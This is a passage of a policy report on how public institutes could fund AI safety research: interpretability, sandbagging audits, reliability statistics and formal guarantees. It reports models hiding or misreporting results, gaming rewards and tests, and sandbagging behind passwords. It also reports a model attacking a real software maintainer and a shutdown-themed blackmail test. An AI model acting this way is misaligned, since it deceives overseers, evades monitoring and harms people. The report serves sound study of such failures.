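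The combined agenda has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Risk assessment includes tests for cyber and biological dangers. Development includes interpretability, as a way to verify that a system does what its designers specified. Song and colleagues did not rank these topics, so an institute could cite them to support almost any technical programme. Combining existing agendas is also a poor way to find neglected research, because a topic that appears in none of them is easy to miss.

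A public funder can make more use of what Song and colleagues call areas of mutual interest, where rivals lose little by sharing their work. Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety, and AI companies could do the same with thresholds for unacceptable risk. But when everyone benefits from a piece of research, each company can wait for another to pay for it, so a public institute could fund it instead.

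*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes security more than the previous edition did. It makes society's resilience a fourth part because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its new guide for policymakers begins with cyber misuse, followed by biological and chemical security. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how much mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's inner workings, adds in practice to simpler methods, and they judge that mathematical guarantees are not yet practical for frontier systems.

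Those doubts could justify dropping the research if an institute wants results by the next election, or funding it for longer if it wants them by the next decade. Companies also had some influence, because their staff contributed to both editions and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sat on the 2026 steering committee.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security from a list of 105. The researchers scored each area they knew about from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and on tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

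Six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, with a score for importance times tractability of about 20.2 (4.67 × 4.33). Understanding how language models reason got full marks for importance but only 3.5 for tractability, which put it twelfth with 17.5. Each of these averages comes from three or four people, so one more reply could have changed the order. The two-year limit also favours tests that a small team can build quickly, so a laboratory with seven-year programmes would have to ask about a longer period.

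CFG comes closest to putting interpretability and reliability first, although its applied and hardware programmes could receive more money. UK AISI gives top priority to research on national security and severe harm.

| Source | Starting point | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Trustworthy AI and useful applications | Foundational programme | Foundational programme |
| UK AISI's agenda | Severe harm and national security | Tool for control and alignment | Minor topic |
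| Alignment Project | Dangerous actions by AI systems | One field among many | Indirect, for example through more predictable training |
| Song and colleagues | Broad agreement, without a ranking | Method of verification | Central aim of development |
| Bengio and colleagues | The same, with misuse first in the guide for policymakers | Practical value uncertain | Condition for wider use of AI agents |

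### Putting a number on additionality

None of these bodies publishes a formula for choosing projects, but their criteria suggest one:

score = *p* × *V* × (1 − *q*) / *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *V* is the value of success, *q* is the chance that others would do the work anyway, and *c* is the cost. If *V* and *c* are both in pounds, the score is the additional value the institute can expect for each pound it spends.

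One hypothetical project makes a chatbot give fewer wrong answers to customers. Another looks for a mathematical proof that a model will stay within certain limits.

| | Fewer wrong answers | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 80% | 10% |
| Value of success, *V* | £100 million | £1,000 million |
| Chance that others do it, *q* | 90% | 20% |
| Cost, *c* | £10 million | £20 million |
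| Score without *q* | 8 | 5 |
| Score with *q* | 0.8 | 4 |

An institute that ignored *q* would choose the chatbot project. Once the institute allows for the companies' own plans, the proof is worth five times as much per pound as the chatbot project, even though the proof will probably fail. The two would tie if the chance that others would do the chatbot project fell to 50%. They would also tie, at 0.8, if the proof's chance of success were 2% instead of 10%.

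The formula assumes that anyone else who does the work will succeed. If others are as likely to fail as the institute, and the outcomes are independent, a second attempt has some value. The scores become 2.24 for the chatbot and 4.9 for the proof, so the order stays the same.

For an evaluation, the relevant *q* is the chance that another independent tester with similar access would do the job, which may be low. A company may test its new model for hacking skills whatever the government does, but a public test is still valuable because someone other than the seller runs it. Similarly, public research can still be valuable when a company does the same research but keeps the results secret.

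O'Brien and colleagues' scores don't include *q*. If nobody else would study how models reason, a 14% chance of someone else building the weapons tests would be enough to reverse the order of those two areas. If companies would do much of the work on reasoning, the gap would widen. Scores out of five are a rough basis for this arithmetic, but the example shows how much a ranking can depend on whether others would do the work.

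### Testing the big-bets rule

Suppose a CERN for AI runs 20 programmes, each with a 10% chance of meeting its goal. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. The chance of exactly one success is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 27%, so the chance of two or more is about 61%.

CFG's 10% success rate would mean two successes out of 20 programmes. An institute that correctly judged each programme to have a 10% chance of success would still get fewer than two 39% of the time. If two successes have to pay for all 20 programmes, each must be worth at least ten times the cost of an average programme.

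It is optimistic to assume that the programmes succeed or fail independently of one another. For example, all 20 might need access to the companies' newest models, and the institute might have an even chance of getting it. If each programme has a 20% chance of success with access and no chance without it, the average is still 10% per programme, but the chance that every programme fails rises to about 50%.

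| Programmes | At least one success | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20, with a 10% chance each | 88% | 61% |
| 20, with a 5% chance each | 64% | 26% |
| 20, with a 10% chance on average, all needing the same access | 49% | 47% |
| 5, with a 10% chance each | 41% | 8% |

An institute can reduce this danger by choosing programmes that would fail for different reasons, for example by doing some of its interpretability research on open-weight models. A small institute has fewer options, and with five large, risky programmes it would most likely have no successes after seven years, however well it had chosen them.

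Ministers may find even the good odds hard to accept. On average, 18 of the 20 programmes fail, and each is a named programme with its own budget and a director whom a parliamentary committee can summon. Directors can protect themselves by choosing easy measures of success during the three-month trial. The institute would then have an excellent success rate on paper but would no longer be taking on ambitious, risky programmes.

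### Where the method breaks down

Nobody knows *q*. Delaney and colleagues' forecast that companies would neglect model organisms has already held up poorly. An institute has the same difficulty with less information, since companies keep many of their plans and results private. Its contacts in the companies can help, but a company that wants the state to pay for research has a reason to describe it as neglected.

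Grant applicants are no more reliable on this point. They will say that the research could not happen without money from the Challenge Fund, and may believe it, even though another funder might have funded the work. The institute's own research can also change *q*. A company may cancel a project when it hears that a public laboratory has taken it on, or start one because public research has shown that the idea works.

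UK AISI turned down 41 of the projects it had shortlisted for the Alignment Project. It could find out what share of them went ahead with other money and use that as a rough estimate of *q* for the next round. The estimate would probably be too low for the winners, because the rejected projects were presumably weaker on average.

*V* is also open to argument, and politics can influence it without anyone interfering in a particular grant. A government that values preventing cyberattacks far more than understanding chatbots will get a security programme even if the panel is honest. One that counts help for national industry as a public benefit may end up paying for a company's product development.

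Urgent work can crowd out slow research even when the slow research scores higher. Tests before a model's release have deadlines, and so does the advice a prime minister needs for a parliamentary hearing. UK AISI lists keeping policymakers informed first among its three routes to having an effect. The people best able to advise policymakers quickly are often the ones who could be doing the long-term research.

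An institute is sometimes right to put urgent work first. AI changes so fast that a seven-year study of today's models may be obsolete before it ends, and a warning about a new model is most useful before the model goes on sale. But longer projects suffer when urgent work interrupts them every year.

Funding for the Alignment Project has been hard to predict. When UK AISI announced the 60 winners, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such a change would give a university reason to hesitate before hiring someone for five years, even if urgent work had nothing to do with it.

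CFG's 25% floor is meant to reserve staff and computing power for foundational research, so that managers cannot move them to the latest emergency. It would need an agreed definition of foundational research, applied by someone other than those managers. Otherwise, they could take work on hallucinations that companies were going to do anyway and meet the target by relabelling it as foundational.

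## Interpretability research in public institutes and companies

CFG's 25% floor would protect interpretability and other fields from demands for quick results, which company teams also face. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treated a full understanding of neural networks as their main goal. This may leave an opening for public institutes, depending on what interpretability methods can do and how much access to a model each method needs.

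### How the main methods work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a small test at Anthropic that can illustrate all the main interpretability methods. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result, despite instructions to report results accurately. The transcript shows that the model left out the tool's result, but not where it got 491.

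Interpretability researchers look at a model's activations. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which are its activations. They change with every token, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from answers she already knows to be honest or deceptive. She then looks for the weighted sum that best separates the two groups:

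score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each of them and *b* is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with *h* = (0.9, 0.2), *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The score would be 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, and a probe with its alarm set at zero would go off. A probe like this might flag the token where the model wrote 491. It would give no hint of where the number came from, and it can only detect what somebody thought to train it on.

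Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a question in advance. Researchers developed them because single neurons often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons folds unrelated concepts together. An SAE is a second network that tries to unfold them. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

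*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and nearly every *f* is zero at any one token. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

In the rigged test, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the effect of these features with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output, but the "ends in 91" features had more influence. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool, and then relied on its own figure.

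SAEs can miss concepts altogether, and naming the features is sometimes hard. Natural language autoencoders avoid the naming step by translating activations straight into text. They consist of two modified copies of the model. One turns a list of activations, *h*, into a written description, *z*. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², as small as possible, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

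FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the pair reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. After initial training on ordinary text summaries, the pairs had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which later rose to 0.6 to 0.8.

For the rigged test, the descriptions also suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance. They mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

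The training does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred over several tokens. There is some evidence that the descriptions capture things that affect what the model does. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished poem and fed the difference back into the model, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

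Testers can check a model's written reasoning without access to its activations. Many models write out steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester can change one thing in the prompt and see whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions that thing. In the arithmetic case, the tool could return 491, 492 and 600 on successive runs. If the model answered 491 each time but wrote that it got the answer from the tool, its reasoning would misdescribe how it reached the answer.

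Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after giving it instructions that revealed even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without those instructions, it always gave an odd number.

| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal about the answer 491 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, plus labelled examples | Whether the answer resembles known deception | Looks for one thing, chosen in advance |
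| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | "Ends in 91" was active before the tool ran | Misses some concepts |
| Translation into text | Weights, to train two copies of the model | A readable account of where 491 came from | Invents details |
| Check on written reasoning | Text only, including the full reasoning | Whether the tool's result affects the answer | Can't show what happened inside |

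Someone with a model's weights can use every method in the table, but a tester with an ordinary customer account can use only the last, and only if the company shows the model's reasoning in full.

### How company priorities moved

Anthropic used to be the most prominent supporter of the ambitious programme. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, once wrote that understanding the inner workings of models seemed to be of "overriding importance". The company's interpretability team tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact to produce behaviour.

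Google DeepMind was the first to change its approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that over the previous year their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, and had begun to measure its progress by experiment.

Among other examples, Nanda and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic in which interpretability repaired a broken evaluation without a complete account of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored an unexpectedly low 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. When they ran the tests again, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

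Anthropic's team also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now favoured research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic increasingly needed the team to investigate bad behaviour by its models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Reading what models write was also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

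Lindsey also acknowledged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and how training in one setting affects behaviour in another.

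Translating activations into text suits the new priorities because it can reveal that a model recognises a test even when its written output doesn't mention it. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

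To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. An automatic grader judged the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a set of 186. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, both conversations about designing evaluations. Awareness was higher on actual evaluations and fell when the researchers made them more realistic. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so indirect checks like this are about the best evidence available.

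### What public teams have published

UK AISI now has a Model Transparency team, which studies how testers can monitor models that are becoming harder to interpret. Its most informative published experiment is a contest about sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. A model that sandbagged on a test of hacking skill could be released with weaker safeguards than it needed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) divided researchers into two teams of three or four. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, the sandbaggers, to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The three honest models had to stay within five points of their original scores, but the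 red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

The blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made the models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

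In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by calling them all sandbaggers.

Probes did better than reading transcripts, and detected deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the double negatives caused false alarms, and the blue team was unsure how far to trust the readings. Training worked best, with every sandbagger performing at its full ability after training on a single correct answer to a test question. Some honest models improved too, so training was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

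One game is weak evidence about how often these methods fail. Tossing a coin for each model would give no more than one right answer about 19% of the time. Both sandbagging models came from the same open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a model that had learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to detect than one with a password. The game does show that a determined developer could fool a competent team that used the methods of late 2025, which matters to a government that relies on test results.

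In *Loss of Oversight*, the same team (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examined how long current methods will keep working. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They identified more than 20 ways in which people might lose the ability to monitor AI systems. Written reasoning is currently the most informative signal, but new designs might let models reason or store memories in a form that people can't read. The team considers methods for examining a model's internals promising but too immature to make up for such a loss. Simple probes have begun to appear in commercial use, but more advanced tools are still experimental.

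These forecasts are expert judgements, and some of the experts disagreed, for instance on whether unreadable reasoning will become dominant. Lindsey's update describes the same trend in Anthropic's newest models, which gives the forecast some support.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a university team (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether interpretability methods work at all. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance. If a scan covers 10,000 regions and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear to respond.

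Most of the team works at Université Grenoble Alpes, a French public university. They cite studies in which probes, SAEs and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and testing it against explicit alternatives. In the arithmetic case, a researcher could apply the same tools to a randomised copy of the model. If an "ends in 91" feature also appeared there, finding it in the real model would mean little.

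### Comparing companies and checking their claims

A public team may be able to study several companies' models side by side, which a single company can rarely do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported that their newer models are harder to monitor, but each measured only its own models, so the results don't show which company's models are harder to monitor. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job advertisement, mentions "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs" and suggests a benchmark for comparing how easily people can monitor different systems by reading their reasoning.

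That is a real advantage, but the benchmark was a possible project for new recruits, and it would compare text. The sandbagging game examined the internals of models derived from a single open-weight model. To compare the internals of closed models, a public team would need activations from every company, and each company can set its own terms.

A public team can also check what a company says about its own models. UK AISI's transparency team has reproduced Anthropic's finding that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. Reproducing the effect on other models suggests that it is general, but can't confirm the figures for the company's own model. The team also reviews companies' safety cases and gives its own analysis of their claims before the companies decide on a release.

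The claim that Opus 4.6 privately recognised the blackmail test is harder to check. Anthropic has released its training code and has trained translators for popular open-weight models, so a public team can test whether the method works. To repeat the finding, the team would need Opus 4.6's activations and a translator for them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) also released code in *Circuits Updates* for an improved tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers, and demonstrated it on an open-weight model.

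An incident in July 2026 shows how differently public institutes and companies can investigate. During a UK AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario with different instructions. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

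Anthropic's interpretability team also worked on the case. According to Lindsey, investigations like this often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Replays can show which changes to the instructions affect the model's behaviour, but the company is much better placed to explain why, and it has a stake in the answer.

Some researchers have also worked with both sides. Samuel Marks of Anthropic is an author of both the sandbagging study and the paper on translating activations into text. Kola Ayonrinde worked on the sandbagging study at UK AISI and later led the lens project in an Anthropic fellowship. Such exchanges spread scarce skills, and the sandbagging study's findings were unfavorable to interpretability. But if UK AISI tested Anthropic's translators, it would be checking the work of a recent collaborator.

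For at least some questions, a small team limits an institute less than a lack of access does. The blue team's 240 hours amount to about six weeks of work for one person, but training two copies of a frontier model to describe its activations requires the model's weights and a great deal of computing power.

### Room for long-term questions

The job advertisement also promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". So far the transparency team has mostly used that freedom to study questions that matter to testers now. UK AISI's 2025 agenda was similarly practical. It proposed dealing with sandbagging by using probes for deception, which might take fewer resources or be more effective than other methods. A company's safety team might have chosen much the same projects.

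The research that UK AISI invites from outsiders includes more long-term work. Its Alignment Project asks applicants to show how interpretability methods that rely on text could still work if future models do most of their reasoning without words. For example, researchers often work out what an SAE feature means by highlighting the words that activate it, and with such models there may be nothing to highlight. Nobody yet has a reliable way to edit a model's internal "beliefs", and the project also invites work on this. Researchers can study both questions without the newest commercial model, and a company has little reason to pay for work on the first until it sells a model that reasons mostly without words.

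Researchers outside public bodies are also interested in such questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), the most comprehensive list of them, was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and universities. One of its authors, Joseph Bloom, was then at the nonprofit Decode Research and now leads UK AISI's transparency team.

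### A gap to fill or a poor bet

In the formula for additionality, the change at Anthropic and Google DeepMind lowers *q*, the chance that others will do the work anyway, which makes public money more useful. The change may also be evidence that *p*, the chance of success, is lower than people thought, which would make public money less useful.

Suppose a public institute had put *p* at 10% and *q* at 80% for a programme to understand a large model completely. Leaving value and cost aside, the score was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the companies' withdrawal cuts *q* to 30% and *p* stays the same, the score rises to 0.07. If the institute also lowers *p*, the score is 0.035 at a *p* of 5% and 0.014 at 2%. The break-even point is a *p* of just under 3%, so the withdrawal would have to be very discouraging to outweigh the effect of the lower *q*.

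Anthropic's admission of difficulty should count for a good deal, because its team had the weights, a lot of computing power and a long-standing commitment to the programme. A public institute with less of all three would probably have made less progress. But much of Lindsey's case rests on urgency. A company whose models have attacked real people has good reason to move its researchers to that problem, even if the older programme would succeed in ten years. The argument from urgency should therefore lower *q* but not change *p*.

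Cammarata (2026) thinks the field is giving up just as the problem turns out to be easier than expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, much of which came from an early image model called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are when the design is updated with later improvements and the size and training data stay the same. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open-weight language model have one main job. If that holds generally, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need SAEs to untangle them first.

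Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), a forum writer impressed by Goodfire's results, pointed out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether those results apply to companies' unpublished designs. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still be far from knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

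Méloux and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that several explanations may fit the same network equally well. If so, more money won't reveal which is correct, which counts against spending heavily on a complete account. This is also a problem for near-term tools, because a monitor may rely on an explanation that fits the network but is wrong.

The gap may not last. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If a deal led OpenAI to take up the ambitious programme, *q* would rise again.

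For an institute the size of UK AISI, testing near-term interpretability tools seems a better main programme than pursuing a complete understanding of models. The sandbagging game needed a few people, an open-weight model and some weeks of work, and it exposed weaknesses in probes just as companies were starting to use them. A company that already relies on a probe for monitoring has less reason than a public institute to publish the probe's failures.

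The ambitious version makes more sense as one of 20 programmes at a laboratory of the size CFG proposes, which could tolerate its failure. Open-weight models would let the programme start without a company's permission. It could begin by testing Cammarata's claim about neurons, which would take few resources.

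## Research on measuring and guaranteeing reliability

A hospital may never get a full explanation of how its AI model works, but it still needs to know how often the model will make a dangerous mistake. Publicly funded researchers study how to estimate this by running the model many times and counting the failures. For some systems, they also try to prove mathematically that a certain kind of failure will never happen.

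### Average scores and rare failures

A benchmark score is an average. A model that gets 99.9% of its answers right makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million uses, while one that gets 99.999% right makes about ten. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is often too small to reveal the difference, since the worse model has a 37% chance of a perfect score. That difference may not matter to someone choosing a homework helper, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that uses the model to check prescriptions or a grid operator that uses it to switch power lines.

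In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure very rare failures. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version several times, and each model's most common answer was scored. On a problem about a fish, two of the models were more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed about once in 1,600 versions and the other about once in 3,900.

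The failures also clustered. On a problem about juggling balls, one OpenAI model made 82% of its mistakes on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A model like that is almost perfect for most users and unreliable for a few, and users can't tell from its average score which group they are in.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

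(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A trial might cost $1 for a short question marked automatically, and $100 if an AI agent works for hours or a doctor has to mark the answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $1 a trial | Cost at $100 a trial |
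|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $3 million | $300 million |

These are minimum numbers of trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need some 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. To have a 90% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, the model also needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000, which is much lower than the standard requires.

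Showing that a system has a tiny probability of failure takes very many trials. Statisticians have known this for decades, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper on the point. AI testers often run far fewer trials than they would need. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

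AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, a tester can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, which Kaur considers useful evidence. But the same result barely distinguishes a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. A tester who considered those two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the 1 in 1,000 rate a 44% chance.

### When real use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Suppose a prescription checker fails only for patients with kidney disease, and for 1% of them. If 0.5% of the test patients have the disease, the overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The checker has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and the resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 would be correct for patients like those in the test. But on a kidney ward, it would fail for 1 in 100 patients. More trials with the same mix of patients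 would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to the ward.

An attacker makes this problem worse by looking for inputs that make a model fail. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, or the company may update the model after the test.

The trials are also not always independent. Asking one question 30,000 times gives a good estimate for that question but almost no information about others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023) addresses a related problem by having assessors state in advance how confident they are that a failure in one run makes a failure in the next more or less likely.

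### Getting more from each trial

Because failures cluster in certain kinds of input, Kim and colleagues were able to reduce the number of trials. Their method starts with random inputs, finds the kinds that cause failures, and then samples those more heavily. To correct for this oversampling, it multiplies each failure by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is the input's share of normal use and *Q* is its share of the test. If a kind of problem makes up 1% of normal use and half the test, each failure on it counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. For one model and problem, the method gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer runs.

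The method needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out cases where they saw too few. It also needs *P*, which they knew because they had invented the problems, but a hospital would have to find out how common each kind of patient is.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses failures so rare that comparing a model's failure rates before and after extra training would take a few hundred thousand runs. ALE makes the failure more common, measures its rate under those conditions, and extends the trend back to the real model. The estimate therefore depends on the trend continuing outside the measured range.

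One attempt by skilled attackers can also provide as much evidence as thousands of routine tests. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts without a failure. A team that breaks safe and unsafe models at the same rate provides no evidence, whatever that rate is.

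### How a mathematical guarantee works

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the main public attempt to provide such proofs for systems that involve AI. Its current plan, set out in Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal specification of acceptable behaviour, a proof that the AI's output meets the specification, and a checker that verifies the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because a sound checker will reject a faulty proof.

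Take a hypothetical AI system that chooses a patient's hourly dose of a drug:

- The model of the world is that the body clears 20% of the drug every hour. If *x* is the amount in the body and *u* the next dose, the amount an hour later is 0.8*x* + *u*.
- The specification is that the amount must never exceed 100 mg.
- The proof assumes that the patient starts at or below 100 mg and that no dose exceeds 20 mg. If *x* is at most 100, the amount an hour later is at most 0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100. The same argument works for every later hour.
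- The checker confirms the starting amount, the limit on doses and the arithmetic.

This proof covers every possible sequence of doses within the limit, which no number of trials could do. A proof this short is rarely possible for real systems. For a neural network that controls a power grid, Ammann suggests having AI search for a "neural certificate", a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

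### The objection about wrong assumptions

The main objection is that the specification or the model of the world may be wrong. If a patient's kidneys clear only 10% of the drug an hour, doses of 20 mg will push the amount past 100 mg and eventually close to 200 mg. The patient gets an overdose even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification is also incomplete, since a system that never gives the patient any drug would satisfy it.

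In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann acknowledges that a faulty specification or a wrong assumption weakens any proof that relies on it, and that both are hard to get right for a real system. The programme's response is to help people write and question the assumptions, and to keep checking them while the system runs.

For the drug system, a more cautious model could allow for any clearance rate from 10% to 20%. The largest safe dose would then be 10 mg, because 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100. But patients with healthy kidneys could never stay above about 50 mg, which might be too little to treat them. A monitor could also compare predictions with blood tests. After a 20 mg dose to a patient with 50 mg in the body, the original model predicts 60 mg. A reading of 65 mg would be a reason to switch to a simple backup that stops the doses.

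The reply only partly solves the problem. Evidence for the model of the world has to come from measurements, so the 3/*n* rule still applies. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients clear the drug more slowly than 10% an hour, researchers would need to measure about 30,000 patients and find no exceptions. But the assumption is now written down, so a kidney specialist could spot the error without understanding the AI.

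### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, is due to end in late 2027 and has a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. The University of Oxford (2025) announced in April that nine British teams would work on uses in fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

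In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to select a team to develop specialised AI that would use the programme's tools. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, which means that *q* in the additionality formula had risen. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

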